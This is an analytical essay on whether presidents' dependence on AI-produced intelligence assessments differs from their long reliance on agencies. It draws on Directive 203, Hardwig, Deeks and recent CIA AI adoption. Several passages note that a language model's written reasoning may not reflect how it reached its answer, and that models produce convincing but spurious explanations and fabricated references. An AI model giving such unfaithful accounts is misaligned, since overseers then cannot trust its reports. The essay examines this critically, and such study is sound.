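# AI Opacity and Leaders' Long Dependence on Intelligence They Cannot Verify

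## How intelligence reaches a leader, and six ways to check it

An intelligence assessment is an intelligence agency's written judgment about what is true abroad or likely to happen. Agencies usually base these judgments on incomplete and secret evidence, and the presidents and prime ministers who act on them can rarely verify them. *AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes this as delegation, in which decisionmakers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and then to interpret what it finds.

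Agencies have begun to give some of that work to AI systems, including large language models, which train on vast amounts of text and produce answers piece by piece from learned numerical weights. People disagree about whether this changes a leader's position. On the continuity view, dependence on AI advice is the same in kind as the old dependence on agencies. On the new-dependence view, AI's speed, scale and uninspectable reasoning make the dependence different in kind. On the testability view, people can test AI advice in ways they cannot test human advice, so dependence on it could be better founded than dependence on agencies. All three are claims about what a leader can check, which depends on how a judgment reaches the leader and what is lost on the way.

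### From source to leader

In a hypothetical case, a president wants to know whether a foreign government will test a new long-range missile within six months.

Collection comes first. A case officer meets an official in the foreign defence ministry who has heard talk of a test. A satellite photographs vehicles at the launch site, and an intercept station records a call about fuel deliveries. The case officer's report leaves out the official's name, because a leak could get him killed, and instead describes him as, for example, "an official with indirect access and a good reporting record". Anything the case officer noticed in the meeting, such as a hesitation or a grudge against the minister, is lost unless the case officer wrote it down.

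Analysts then read the reports from all the collectors together, usually without ever meeting a source. One of them may suspect for a week that the vehicles belong to a routine exercise, and then drop the idea. The raw reports stay in the agency's files, but the dropped idea may not even be recorded there. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that the hypotheses an analyst entertained and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". The article is by people who build AI-based intelligence systems, and it promotes their own system, which records these steps, as the remedy. One can accept its account of the loss without accepting that remedy.

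Other agencies join in on large questions. The most formal joint product of the US agencies is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), an assessment of a single question in which agencies may record dissents. The CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made* dates the first to the autumn of 1950. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* links NIEs to North Korea's surprise invasion of the South that summer, and reports that up to seventeen agencies and departments have been involved in more recent times. NIEs look forward and cover only foreign developments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, they do not directly compare US and foreign capabilities, and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts, is responsible for them.

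An NIE starts with terms of reference, which set out the questions it will address. Sherman Kent (1975), who had run the CIA's estimates office, listed the stages that followed in his day: contributions from the agencies, a draft, coordination of the draft with the agencies' representatives, and final clearance by a board. At that last stage, an agency that still disagreed could enter a formal dissent. Under the principles the CIA has described, any agency may dissent from any or all parts of an estimate, and policymakers stay out of both the analysis and the coordination.

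Keeping policymakers out of the agencies' debate guards against politicization, the bending of intelligence judgments to suit what policymakers want, but it also means that the president does not see the debate. Suppose one agency thought the missile test was almost certain, another put it at even odds, and they settled on "likely". Unless someone dissents in writing, the president cannot tell this compromise from a "likely" that every agency agreed on from the start.

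### What the written product has to contain

Intelligence Community Directive 203 governs the finished analysis that the president reads. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the current version as *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has amended it since. Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality, including the age of the information, the source's access, the source's possible motives or bias, and possible deception by an adversary. These details partly make up for not naming the source.

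The Directive is unusually exact about uncertainty. When analysts express a likelihood, they must use a term from a fixed scale that assigns each term a percentage range, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). "Likely" means 55 to 80%, so a president who reads that a missile test is likely should still allow for a 20 to 45% chance that it won't happen. Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgment is, including how many sources it has and how recent the information is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

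Analysts must identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses, especially where uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have severe effects. They should also name indicators, which are developments that would change the judgment if detected. In the missile case, analysts should again include the possibility of a routine exercise, and might note that the vehicles leaving within a week would favour it. Other provisions require analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, explain when a judgment has changed since the last paper, and tell the reader about significant differences between agencies.

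A leader can see whether a paper has these parts, but it is harder to tell whether they are right. The agency writes the description of the source, and only someone with access to the files can compare it with what the case officer knew.

The oral briefing is the last step. For a US president it often centres on the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary that a briefer may present in person; some presidents have preferred to read it and others to listen. Speaking compresses the judgment again. A written judgment that the test is likely, with an explanation that this rests mostly on a single source and a dissent in a footnote, can become "they'll probably test by spring". But the president can question the briefer, which isn't possible with a written page.

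### Opacity and its causes

A judgment is opaque when the person relying on it cannot find out how the adviser reached it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a study of machine-learning systems such as spam filters, distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and the nature of the process itself. The third would remain even if everyone were open and well trained, because a learned system combines a very large number of features at once in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning.

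The missile estimate, which needed no machine learning, shows all of these to some degree. The official's name is secret. A president who asked for the satellite photograph would lack the expertise to interpret it, since an untrained eye cannot tell a fuel truck from a water truck. And an analyst who has studied the country for twenty years may be sure that a test is coming without being able to fully explain why.

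The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys had earlier given a stricter account in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know all of this, given the kind of creature that person is. Opacity is therefore relative to the person and the time. The missile source is opaque to the president but not to the case officer, who could in principle tell the president the name. Clearances can remove opacity caused by secrecy, and training can remove opacity caused by lack of expertise, at least in principle and for a few people. Neither can remove essential opacity, and much of the dispute about AI advice is over whether such advice is essentially opaque and whether an experienced analyst's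 intuition is too.

### Six checks, and who can carry them out

A leader who cannot redo an agency's work can still test it. In the missile case the six checks would look like this:

1. Seeing the evidence: the president asks for the launch-site photographs and the text of the intercepted call.
2. Following the reasoning: the president reads how the estimate gets from fuel deliveries to a test within six months, and looks for a gap.
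3. Questioning the adviser: the president asks the briefer what would change her mind.
4. Getting an independent second opinion: another team works from the same reports without seeing the first answer.
5. Comparing past advice with outcomes: staff count how often the events that the agency called "likely" actually happened.
6. Holding someone responsible: if the estimate proves badly wrong, the director has to account for it and may lose the job.

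A president can question a briefer, read an argument and dismiss a director without anyone's help. Holding someone responsible in this way requires an identifiable person at the end of the chain. In its early account of the estimates, the CIA named the Director of Central Intelligence, at the time John McCone, as the person ultimately responsible for them. A president can also look at some of the evidence, usually with an interpreter's help, but nobody running a government has time to do this for more than a handful of judgments.

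People with the clearances, training and time that the leader lacks do the remaining checks on the leader's behalf. Under Directive 203 every agency must run a programme that evaluates its finished papers against the standards, and ODNI conducts reviews across the agencies and reports the findings to Congress. An ombuds, whose office the Directive makes independent, hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicization. Kent's list included "post-mortems", which identified deficiencies in the intelligence, and studies of the validity of old estimates.

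Delegated checks can come very late. In February 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 of the agency's reports. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had identified them among hundreds of reports from the previous decade as falling short on analytic standards and political independence. One of the three that the agency released dated from January 2015. The CIA's statement covers impartiality and method but not whether the judgments came true, so this was a check on reasoning, not outcomes. A leader who relies on such a review also depends on the reviewers, who may have leanings of their own.

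Some claims can't be checked by the time a leader has to decide. If the foreign leader has not yet made up his mind about the missile test, there is no decision for a spy to discover. If the only human source is lying and no other evidence bears on the claim, even the most careful reviewer will find the report well sourced. Later evidence settles some of these questions, as it did for the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons once inspectors could search the country. Others are never settled. If a president acts on a warning and the test does not happen, it may never become clear whether the warning was wrong or the action worked.

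### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Software turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, in which billions of weights determine how much each number counts in the next layer. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training sets the weights. The developer's software compares the model's prediction of each next token in a passage with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly.

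If such a model is asked the missile question, it might assign a probability of 0.6 to "likely" and 0.2 to "unlikely" when it reaches the word that gives its judgment (the numbers are made up). These are probabilities for the next word, not for a missile test, so it would be a mistake to read them as percentages on the Directive 203 scale. The model's weights also don't contain a sentence that gives the reason for the answer.

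Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning produced before or alongside the answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so if the model first writes several lines about fuel deliveries and vehicle counts, those lines can change the answer, often for the better. They look much like the argument of an estimate, and they seem to provide the second check without extra work. But the same process writes both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing in it guarantees that the written steps are the ones that produced the conclusion (experimenters have tested how often the two differ). For this reason, the system builders who wrote in The Cipher Brief keep judgment with human analysts and do not accept a model's account of its own reasoning as a faithful record.

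### Where AI stands in intelligence work

In April 2026, at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the report was generated in 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said AI produced the report without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous".

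Those phrases don't make clear how much of the work the machine did. A person may have chosen the question, supplied the material or approved the result. None of the three accounts includes the report's subject or its readers. The CIA has had a machine write a report, but it is not known whether any leader acted on it.

Ellis said that within two years the agency would have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms, where they would flag trends for analysts, edit drafts and compare them against tradecraft standards. Within a decade, Defense One reported, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents and the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". He also said, in a single sentence, that the co-workers would not do the analysts' thinking for them and that they would help draft key judgments. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment and often the only part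 a busy leader reads. The two claims are in some tension, because whoever writes the first draft of a conclusion has some influence over the final version.

Ellis stressed that humans would continue to make the important decisions. Some months later, Ratcliffe gave a similar assurance in a speech the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. He said that good intelligence would always require good judgment and that only people could decide which path to follow. He also promised to take "smart risks", saying that no approach is free of risk. Both assurances are about who decides, but a leader who makes every decision can still base them on a machine's account of the world.

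Some of this is already happening outside the CIA's analytic papers. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. That passage is about satellite imagery and video, where a system may be counting vehicles rather than judging a government's intentions, so it probably doesn't refer to estimates. The same article describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses language models to summarise openly available material and lets analysts question it through a chatbot. It lists sourcing, validation and the proper level of confidence among the questions raised by AI-assisted analysis, and according to Ellis, analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite what the tools produce. Directive 203, as ODNI amended it in 2022, has no provision specific to AI, but its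 sourcing rule covers "methodologies", which arguably obliges analysts to disclose a model's part in a judgment.

By September 2026 the CIA was giving its officers advanced AI models, Ellis told a cybersecurity conference in Washington, and it expected to find more uses for them as it paired them with real-world data. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* also reports that he wants the workforce in five years to be elite, more technical and "minimal". A smaller staff would have fewer people to review what the models write, though the models could take over some of the reviewing. An AI co-worker that compares drafts against tradecraft standards would be a first step toward that.

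## The case that dependence on AI is nothing new

Suppose the missile estimate came from an AI system. The president would have a conclusion, some account of the evidence, and neither the time nor the training to redo the work, which is roughly where presidents have stood since the first NIE in 1950. As an argument, the continuity view runs like this:

1. Leaders have always acted on judgments that they could not verify.
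2. AI advice is another judgment that they cannot verify.
3. If a leader cannot verify either of two sources of advice, depending on one is the same in kind as depending on the other.
4. So dependence on AI advice is not new in kind.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two premises alone. A patient who trusts a doctor and a gambler who trusts a tip both act on something they cannot verify, but hardly anyone would call that the same kind of dependence. The third premise supplies the missing step, but the example casts some doubt on it, since another doctor could check the diagnosis, while perhaps nobody could check the tip.

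### Why leaders act on what they cannot verify

Martin describes intelligence as delegation, and his examples are of people who cannot be present to see for themselves. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles. On this account, a better agency would still leave leaders unable to verify what it tells them, because a leader who could verify it firsthand would have had no reason to delegate.

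Secrecy and distance keep leaders from checking intelligence, but so does a lack of expertise. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argued that public decision-makers of every sort cannot avoid depending on expert testimony, and that experts depend on it too, especially when a claim crosses from one field into another. For example, an imagery specialist who reads that an intercepted call mentioned fuel takes the linguist's word for it. Willard saw a dilemma in this dependence, because deferring to authorities is presumptively rational but closes off debate. He did not think telling people to master complex fields for themselves was a satisfactory solution.

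Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), a philosophical paper about laypeople and experts, examines how such reliance can be rational. In its central case, a layperson, B, believes a proposition p because an expert, A, believes it. B has no evidence for p, but has good reason to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, because A has carried out the necessary inquiry. In the missile case, B is the president, A is the analyst, and p is the claim that a test will take place within six months. The launch-site photographs are evidence about the test, while the analyst's twenty years of work on the country are evidence only of her expertise.

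Hardwig held that a belief based on another person's evidence can be rational even if the believer has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot judge the evidence and would not understand the other person's reasons. Otherwise, he argued, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

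He also thought that laypeople's ways of checking experts achieve little. Asking the right questions exposes only the more obvious frauds. If the president finds what looks like a gap in the estimate's reasoning, only someone with the analyst's expertise can say whether it is one. Consulting a second expert gives the layperson another person to trust. If Hardwig is right, a president who follows the reasoning, questions the briefer and asks for a second opinion still depends on experts. This argument is probably the best support for the first premise.

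Experts, like laypeople, often depend on claims they cannot verify. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the groups that analysed it measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Hardwig wrote that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. The same may be true of contributors to a National Intelligence Estimate, which can draw on as many as seventeen agencies.

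Hardwig allowed that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure. A president who suspects politicization has such a reason. Hardwig added that bad faith matters less among fellow experts, who can test an argument whatever its author's motives and will find the culprit out. This check looks weaker in intelligence than in physics, because secrecy limits who may do the testing. He also conceded that when the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or choose one of them by admittedly non-rational means. A president who receives a dissent shortly before a decision is due cannot suspend belief for long.

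### Whether an AI system is one more adviser

The way agencies already work gives the second premise some support. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a programme that automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, The Cipher Brief reports, so that analysts can sort through millions of intercepts and concentrate on the few that matter. According to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece on analytic methods, the agency that handles satellite imagery and maps was taking in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023, or about six billion a day, far more than any staff could look at. If software picked out and translated the call about fuel deliveries, the president was relying on a machine before a language model drafted anything. Holders of the continuity view can fairly ask when the new kind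 of dependence began. That question doesn't settle the matter, because a gradual change can still produce something very different.

The term "delegation" can also apply to machines. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a single framework for handing tasks to "other AI agents and humans alike". The framework covers the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the task itself. Martin's definition leaves open whether intelligence officers may pass on some of the interpreting. If they pass it to a machine, the leader has delegated to the agency and the agency to the machine. This is a longer chain of the sort Hardwig described, provided that responsibility passes along it.

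There is also a historical precedent. In 1960 Joseph Becker, a pioneer of information technology, published an article about computers in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal. In *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026), a senior CIA analyst, asked an AI model to rewrite the article, replacing "computer" with "AI" and changing as little else as possible. Much of it still read plausibly, including Becker's remarks on staff who feared the machine "taking over", on retraining, and on software that would match incoming cables to each analyst's interests.

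Other passages hold up less well with "AI" in them. Becker had written that the machine does not think and only goes through a predetermined set of operations. Malphurs observes that this was a description in 1960, but that the same sentence about AI is a contested claim. He concludes that the continuity is in how institutions react to a new tool, and he denies that it shows the technology is the same. He also lists four differences. Analysts can use AI in ordinary language, without a programmer or a machine room, which makes it harder to control. It spreads through a workforce faster than computers did, though institutions absorb it slowly. Its uses extend to drafting, summarising and comparing documents. Adversaries can also use it to deceive.

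Malphurs therefore supports a weaker claim than the continuity view, and the precedent is least helpful in the sentence about predetermined operations. A programmer in 1960 could in principle list the operations a computer had gone through and check them by hand. Someone who did the same for a language model would have a list of billions of multiplications that didn't explain the answer. Becker's article is a good guide to how an agency will behave when AI arrives, but it is little help in judging whether anybody can verify what the AI produces.

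Malphurs also used AI to help draft his article, and he reports that its text sounded a little more complete and certain than the material justified. He compared it to a clever drafter who had read widely but not yet learned restraint. Agencies have always employed people like that and had experienced editors review their work. The comparison supports the view that dependence on AI is nothing new, as long as the editor can find the drafter's mistakes.

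Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, rejects the second premise. She writes in the same issue of the journal that AI cannot think, so its output would not count as another judgment. Part of her evidence is weak. She notes that a language model, when asked whether it can reason, will answer that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. That answer comes from the model's training, like any other, and would be no better as evidence if it were "yes". Her account of what analysts do is more useful. They form hypotheses, weigh competing interpretations, assess confidence, bring out dissent and build consensus. Dissent and consensus require several parties who might disagree, and a single model writing a single draft does not provide them.

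A defender of the second premise can answer that the president acts on the sentence "a test is likely", and that what matters is whether there are good grounds for it, not who or what wrote it. But this is hard to reconcile with Hardwig, who insisted that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If an AI system summarises reports by the case officer and the imagery analysts, the chain still ends with them. If the system itself infers that a test is likely, it is less clear where the chain ends. Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert because the expert has conducted a sustained and systematic inquiry. Writing in 1985, Hardwig had no need to consider whether a program that processes ten thousand reports in a minute has conducted such an inquiry.

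One could still trust the system because its forecasts usually come true, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. That may be perfectly reasonable, but it is an argument from track record, which Hardwig's paper does not contain. His defence of trust supports the continuity view only where somebody has good reason to think that the system has good reasons for its forecasts.

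### When honest explanation fails

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which explanation can fail even between people who are honest, rational and motivated, who communicate perfectly, and who want the same thing. An analyst might therefore be unable to explain herself even if the president asked, which weakens one objection to the continuity view.

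They represent what each party knows as a network of concepts. The explainer's network has *N* concepts, of which *K* also appear in the listener's. The concept to be explained is not one of these *K*. At each step the explainer tries one concept. If the listener already has it, the explainer can build a path from it to the new one, and the explanation succeeds. If not, the explainer tries another. Neither knows in advance which concepts they share, or how many.

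In the simplest version, every concept in the explainer's network links to every other, and the average number of steps to success is *N* / (*K* + 1). An analyst with 1,000 relevant concepts who shares 99 of them with the president would need 10 steps on average. If they shared only 9, she would need 100.

The two of them may give up well before that. Every attempt takes effort, and every failure suggests that they share less than they had hoped. If the president starts out thinking that every possible amount of overlap is equally likely, the paper's formulas imply that the first attempt has a one in two chance of success. After one failure the next attempt has a one in three chance, after two failures one in four, and so on. If a successful explanation is worth ten times the effort of a single attempt, then after nine failures a tenth attempt is no longer worth making. They may still share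 a concept that would have made everything clear, but since they haven't found it, the president has to accept the estimate on trust or set it aside.

This supports the continuity view because it makes failed explanation an ordinary event that can happen without a machine or bad faith. If anything, the model makes explanation look easier than it is, since it assumes that the listener will accept a chain of steps of any length, which presidents often won't do.

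Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust cannot adapt it or pass it on properly. They also expect explanation to be harder with AI, which represents knowledge differently from people. In the formula, that means a smaller *K*, and when *K* is already small, losing a few more shared concepts adds many steps. Defenders of the continuity view can call this a difference of degree.

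Their other worry is harder to answer. Language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations, and people who find them satisfying may ask for fewer explanations later. The model of the president and the analyst assumes an honest explainer, so its result does not apply to a system whose stated reasons did not produce its answer. It also leaves out the president's staff. A national security adviser who once worked on arms control shares far more concepts with the analyst than the president does, and could continue the questioning where the president gave up.

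### The charge of a double standard

People who demand that an AI system reveal how it reached a conclusion may be asking for something no analyst has ever given them. Experiments on introspection suggest that people are often wrong about what influenced their decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and colleagues worried that critics were holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimated how transparent human decision-makers are. The paper is about automated decisions in general and predates the current language models.

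Zerilli and colleagues proposed holding human and algorithmic decisions to the same standard of explanation. People normally explain someone's actions by citing beliefs and goals, and nobody asks for the state of the person's neurons. Zerilli and colleagues wanted algorithmic decisions explained at that level too, rather than through the system's inner workings. Suppose an analyst tells the president that fuel has arrived at the site and that fuel also arrived before the last test. Most presidents would accept that as a reason to expect another test. On this view, a president who hears the same reason from an AI system and then insists on seeing its internal computations is applying a double standard.

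Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that people should sometimes require more transparency from algorithms than from one another. They gave two arguments for this double standard and described two kinds of situation in which it is right. One setting they had in mind was automated transport.

One could argue for a stricter standard in intelligence because people have long experience of how other people go wrong. An analyst who is mistaken about the missile test has probably erred in a way a colleague could guess, such as overrating a source she recruited herself. Her short explanation is enough partly because her listeners can fill in the rest. A language model might produce the same sentence about fuel for a reason no colleague would think of, such as a quirk in how the intercepts were formatted. Listeners who relied on their experience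 of people to fill in the rest would then get it wrong, so they have reason to ask the model for more. This is an objection to the third premise. On this view, the president can verify neither adviser but knows more about how the analyst might go wrong.

The double-standard charge is also not enough to establish the continuity view, because it concerns only what is fair to demand. Even if it is unfair to expect more openness from machines than from people, presidents may still be able to check less of a machine's output than of an analyst's. Likewise, a good reason for a stricter standard would not necessarily show that dependence on AI is worse. Someone might ask more of an AI system simply because engineers can examine its inner workings and nobody can examine an analyst's.

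### What "verify" has to mean

The argument depends on what "verify" means. If it means checking a judgment personally, the first premise is plainly true, and Martin, Willard and Hardwig explain why. But the third premise is then too weak to rely on, for the reason that separates the patient from the gambler. If "verify" also covers checks by other people on the leader's behalf, the third premise becomes much more plausible, because two sources of advice that nobody can check do seem to leave a leader in the same position. But the first premise then becomes a bold historical claim, because it implies that even the reviewers, rival agencies and staff with access to the files could not verify the old judgments.

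*Trust in Science*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, distinguishes opaque from translucent dependence and allows for mixtures of the two. Roughly, dependence is translucent when the person relying on a piece of work has the expertise to assess it but has not done it personally. The president's dependence on the analyst is mostly opaque, but the senior officer who reviews her draft has done her job, so his dependence is translucent. If a language model replaces the analyst, the president may notice no difference, while the reviewing officer can no longer tell from his own experience how the draft was produced.

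Those who argue that dependence on AI is nothing new have to show that leaders' earlier dependence on intelligence was as unchecked as they claim. Official standards don't settle the question. The Cipher Brief recounts that US intelligence agencies adopted common standards after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The methods behind those standards encourage analysts to "show their work", but the same article warns that such methods can become a bureaucratic performance.

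The continuity view is stronger if people with access, time and skill tried to check the old judgments and could not. Showing that agencies badly misled their leaders, over Iraq or over the supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960, is not enough, because people may have neglected checks they could have made. Someone could have read an ignored dissent, or a reviewer could have opened a file that was left unopened. If the failures came from this kind of neglect, the judgments were checkable, and the continuity view holds only if AI advice is checkable to the same extent.

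## The case that AI creates a new kind of dependence

In 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* argued in The Wall Street Journal that knowledge from AI differs categorically from what science has produced since the Enlightenment. Its authors were Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. If they are right, a president who relies on an AI system's missile estimate is in a different position from earlier presidents, even if the written estimate looks the same.

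Writers who take this view tend to combine claims about speed, about scale and about reasoning that nobody can inspect. These claims should be considered separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. An extra week would help a president whose advice arrives too fast to question, but it would not help if nobody could explain the system's conclusion.

### Speed, scale and uninspectable reasoning

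Bellaby (2024) writes in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’* that AI lets agencies analyse what they collect at speeds and in ways that were not possible before. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that faster advice can speed up the decisions of the people who receive it and leave less time for human oversight. Suppose a system revises its estimate of the chance of a missile test whenever a new report comes in, giving 60% at nine o'clock, 75% at noon and 50% at three. By the time the president's staff have worked out why the figure rose at noon, it is out of date.

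The claim about scale concerns both the amount of text a model draws on and the number of users who share it. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that ChatGPT had drawn on billions of items of text, more than any person could remember and distil. They expected there to be few large models, each serving many thousands of people and businesses, because such models cost a great deal to train and much less to run. Erskine and Miller describe how commercial models reached US national security agencies in late 2024, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements with defence-industry partners. Two agencies that bought their tools from different contractors could therefore be consulting the same model without the president knowing.

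The claim about reasoning is the most ambitious. Enlightenment science advanced by steps that people could test and teach, whereas the Wall Street Journal essay describes AI as producing results without explaining how or why. Kissinger had made this point at a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2021, after Schmidt described scientists who used one neural network to generate candidate antibiotics and another to grade them by how much they differed from existing ones. The resulting drug appeared to work very well. Kissinger commented that the scientists knew it worked but did not know why. The Publishers Weekly review of *Genesis*, a later book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the technology consultant Craig Mundie, quotes their fear of "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

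One of the essay's examples supports its argument less than intended. The essay describes asking ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the others were convincing fabrications. Nobody could explain the errors, but Kissinger or a librarian could spot them, and almost anybody could check the list. A leader should worry more about a conclusion that nobody can check.

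### A secret institution with an opaque system inside it

The law professor Ashley Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, has given the best-known account of how AI's opacity combines with secrecy. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) treats national security decision-making as a black box, closed by classification, and AI as a second box inside it. In a podcast about the book (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks explained that people inside the government see very different amounts. A Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets may know nothing of a counterterrorism operation, while a few senior officials can see almost anything. Their seniority does not let them see inside the AI, because even the computer scientists who design these systems struggle to understand how they produce their results.

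The first box remains when AI adds a second. If an AI system drafts the missile estimate, the official in the defence ministry still needs protection and the agency still withholds his name. A reviewer with full clearance can still read the case officer's file and look at the photographs. Previously she could also ask the analyst why one official's report had outweighed the possibility of a routine exercise. She can ask the system the same question, but Deeks warns that its explanation may be invented, even if it sounds sensible. Secrecy probably also makes the second box harder to open, because most researchers who study AI systems have no access to one that runs on classified reports.

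Deeks's main concern is how Congress, the courts and the public can hold the executive to account. The president is already inside the outer box, so the image of a double black box fits a senator better than it fits the leader whom the agencies advise. The image still matters to the leader because some of the people Deeks writes about make checks on the leader's behalf. Patel (2025), a civil liberties lawyer, gives examples in a review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially when a private contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report, in which case they won't know to ask about it.

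Patel finds that Deeks's book amply demonstrates its thesis. She notes that others had already pointed out the combination of secrecy and opacity, but credits Deeks with showing in detail how it obstructs accountability. She is less sure of Deeks's remedies. Deeks proposes a statute requiring the executive to report high-risk uses of AI to Congress, much as it reports covert actions. Patel objects that such rules assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. She also asks whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the reports. Deeks wants the executive to be radically transparent about its plans, but Patel is not optimistic, given the agencies' liking for secrecy. Still, she points out that the government has released redacted opinions of the secret surveillance court, so it can probably disclose more than it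 usually claims it can.

Many of these difficulties would arise with any complicated technical programme that ran continuously, so they are reasons to expect weak oversight but don't show that the dependence is new. Deeks made a more relevant admission in the podcast when she said that oversight would probably reach the inner box only indirectly. Officials who expect Congress to ask for a system's explanation have a reason to build systems that give one. Congress could also withhold money until a system was accurate enough, which would work without anyone seeing inside it.

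### Where the knowledge is

In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, a 2024 seminar at the Australian National University, the international relations scholar Sarah Logan argued that intelligence analysis inherently suffers from shortages of information and knowledge, and that language models would make both worse. She traced the risk to the wider information landscape, especially the rise of private companies in data markets and the changes in intelligence after September 11, 2001.

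Dover's *The impact of large language models on intelligence* starts from what looks like the opposite premise. Information science used to ask how to make meaning from scarce data, and Dover says the problem is now abundance. The two premises may apply to different material. There could be ten thousand articles and commercial satellite images about the foreign missile programme, while only five people know what the foreign leader intends. A system could turn the ten thousand items into a full and confident page even if none of them came from someone in a position to know. If several hundred repeated the same rumour, it might look well corroborated. A shortage of knowledge would then be harder to notice than when the file held three thin reports.

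Pfaff denies that AI can think but regards it as a new participant in analysis. Earlier technology gave analysts more data and processed it faster, but people still did the reasoning. Generative AI, she argues, becomes a co-author of that reasoning and can shape how analysts frame a problem before they have formed a view. Suppose an analyst asks a model what the vehicles at the launch site might be doing, and it lists four possibilities but leaves out a routine exercise. The analyst weighs the four carefully, and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the argument because the mistake was in the model's list.

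A colleague could have given her the same incomplete list. Pfaff answers that a model can enter the reasoning repeatedly, more consistently and on a larger scale than any colleague could, so the same omission might appear in the work of fifty analysts. She also fears that junior analysts will lose the exchanges with mentors through which they learn judgment. Her remedies, which include labelling what the AI contributed, describing the prompts and keeping audit logs, would make part of the AI's influence visible afterwards, which is not possible with a colleague's passing remark.

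*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives an account of knowledge held by groups that explains why it might matter that the reasoning has moved. Hila separates reflective justification, which a person has by understanding the grounds for a belief, from justification that comes from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge has three conditions: people understand the basis on which they judge a claim true; where they don't, they consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources; and they have a duty to do both within their fields of competence.

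The analyst and the president are like Hardwig's expert and layperson. The analyst meets the first condition, and the president meets the second by relying on the agency. If a language model takes over the analyst's work and she only forwards its answer, the president's source may be just as reliable as before, but nobody in the agency has the grounds for the answer any longer.

Hila expects this to happen because the models are reliable. The more often the answers are right, the less reason anyone has to understand them. Better accuracy would not solve this problem, which is separate from that of the fabricated references. The loss would be gradual, and an agency could slow it by requiring analysts to work out some questions themselves. Hila holds that models pass on information whose grounds people established earlier. That is roughly right for the range of a known missile, but not for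 an inference that the system itself draws from this month's reports.

### From "the leader cannot" to "nobody can"

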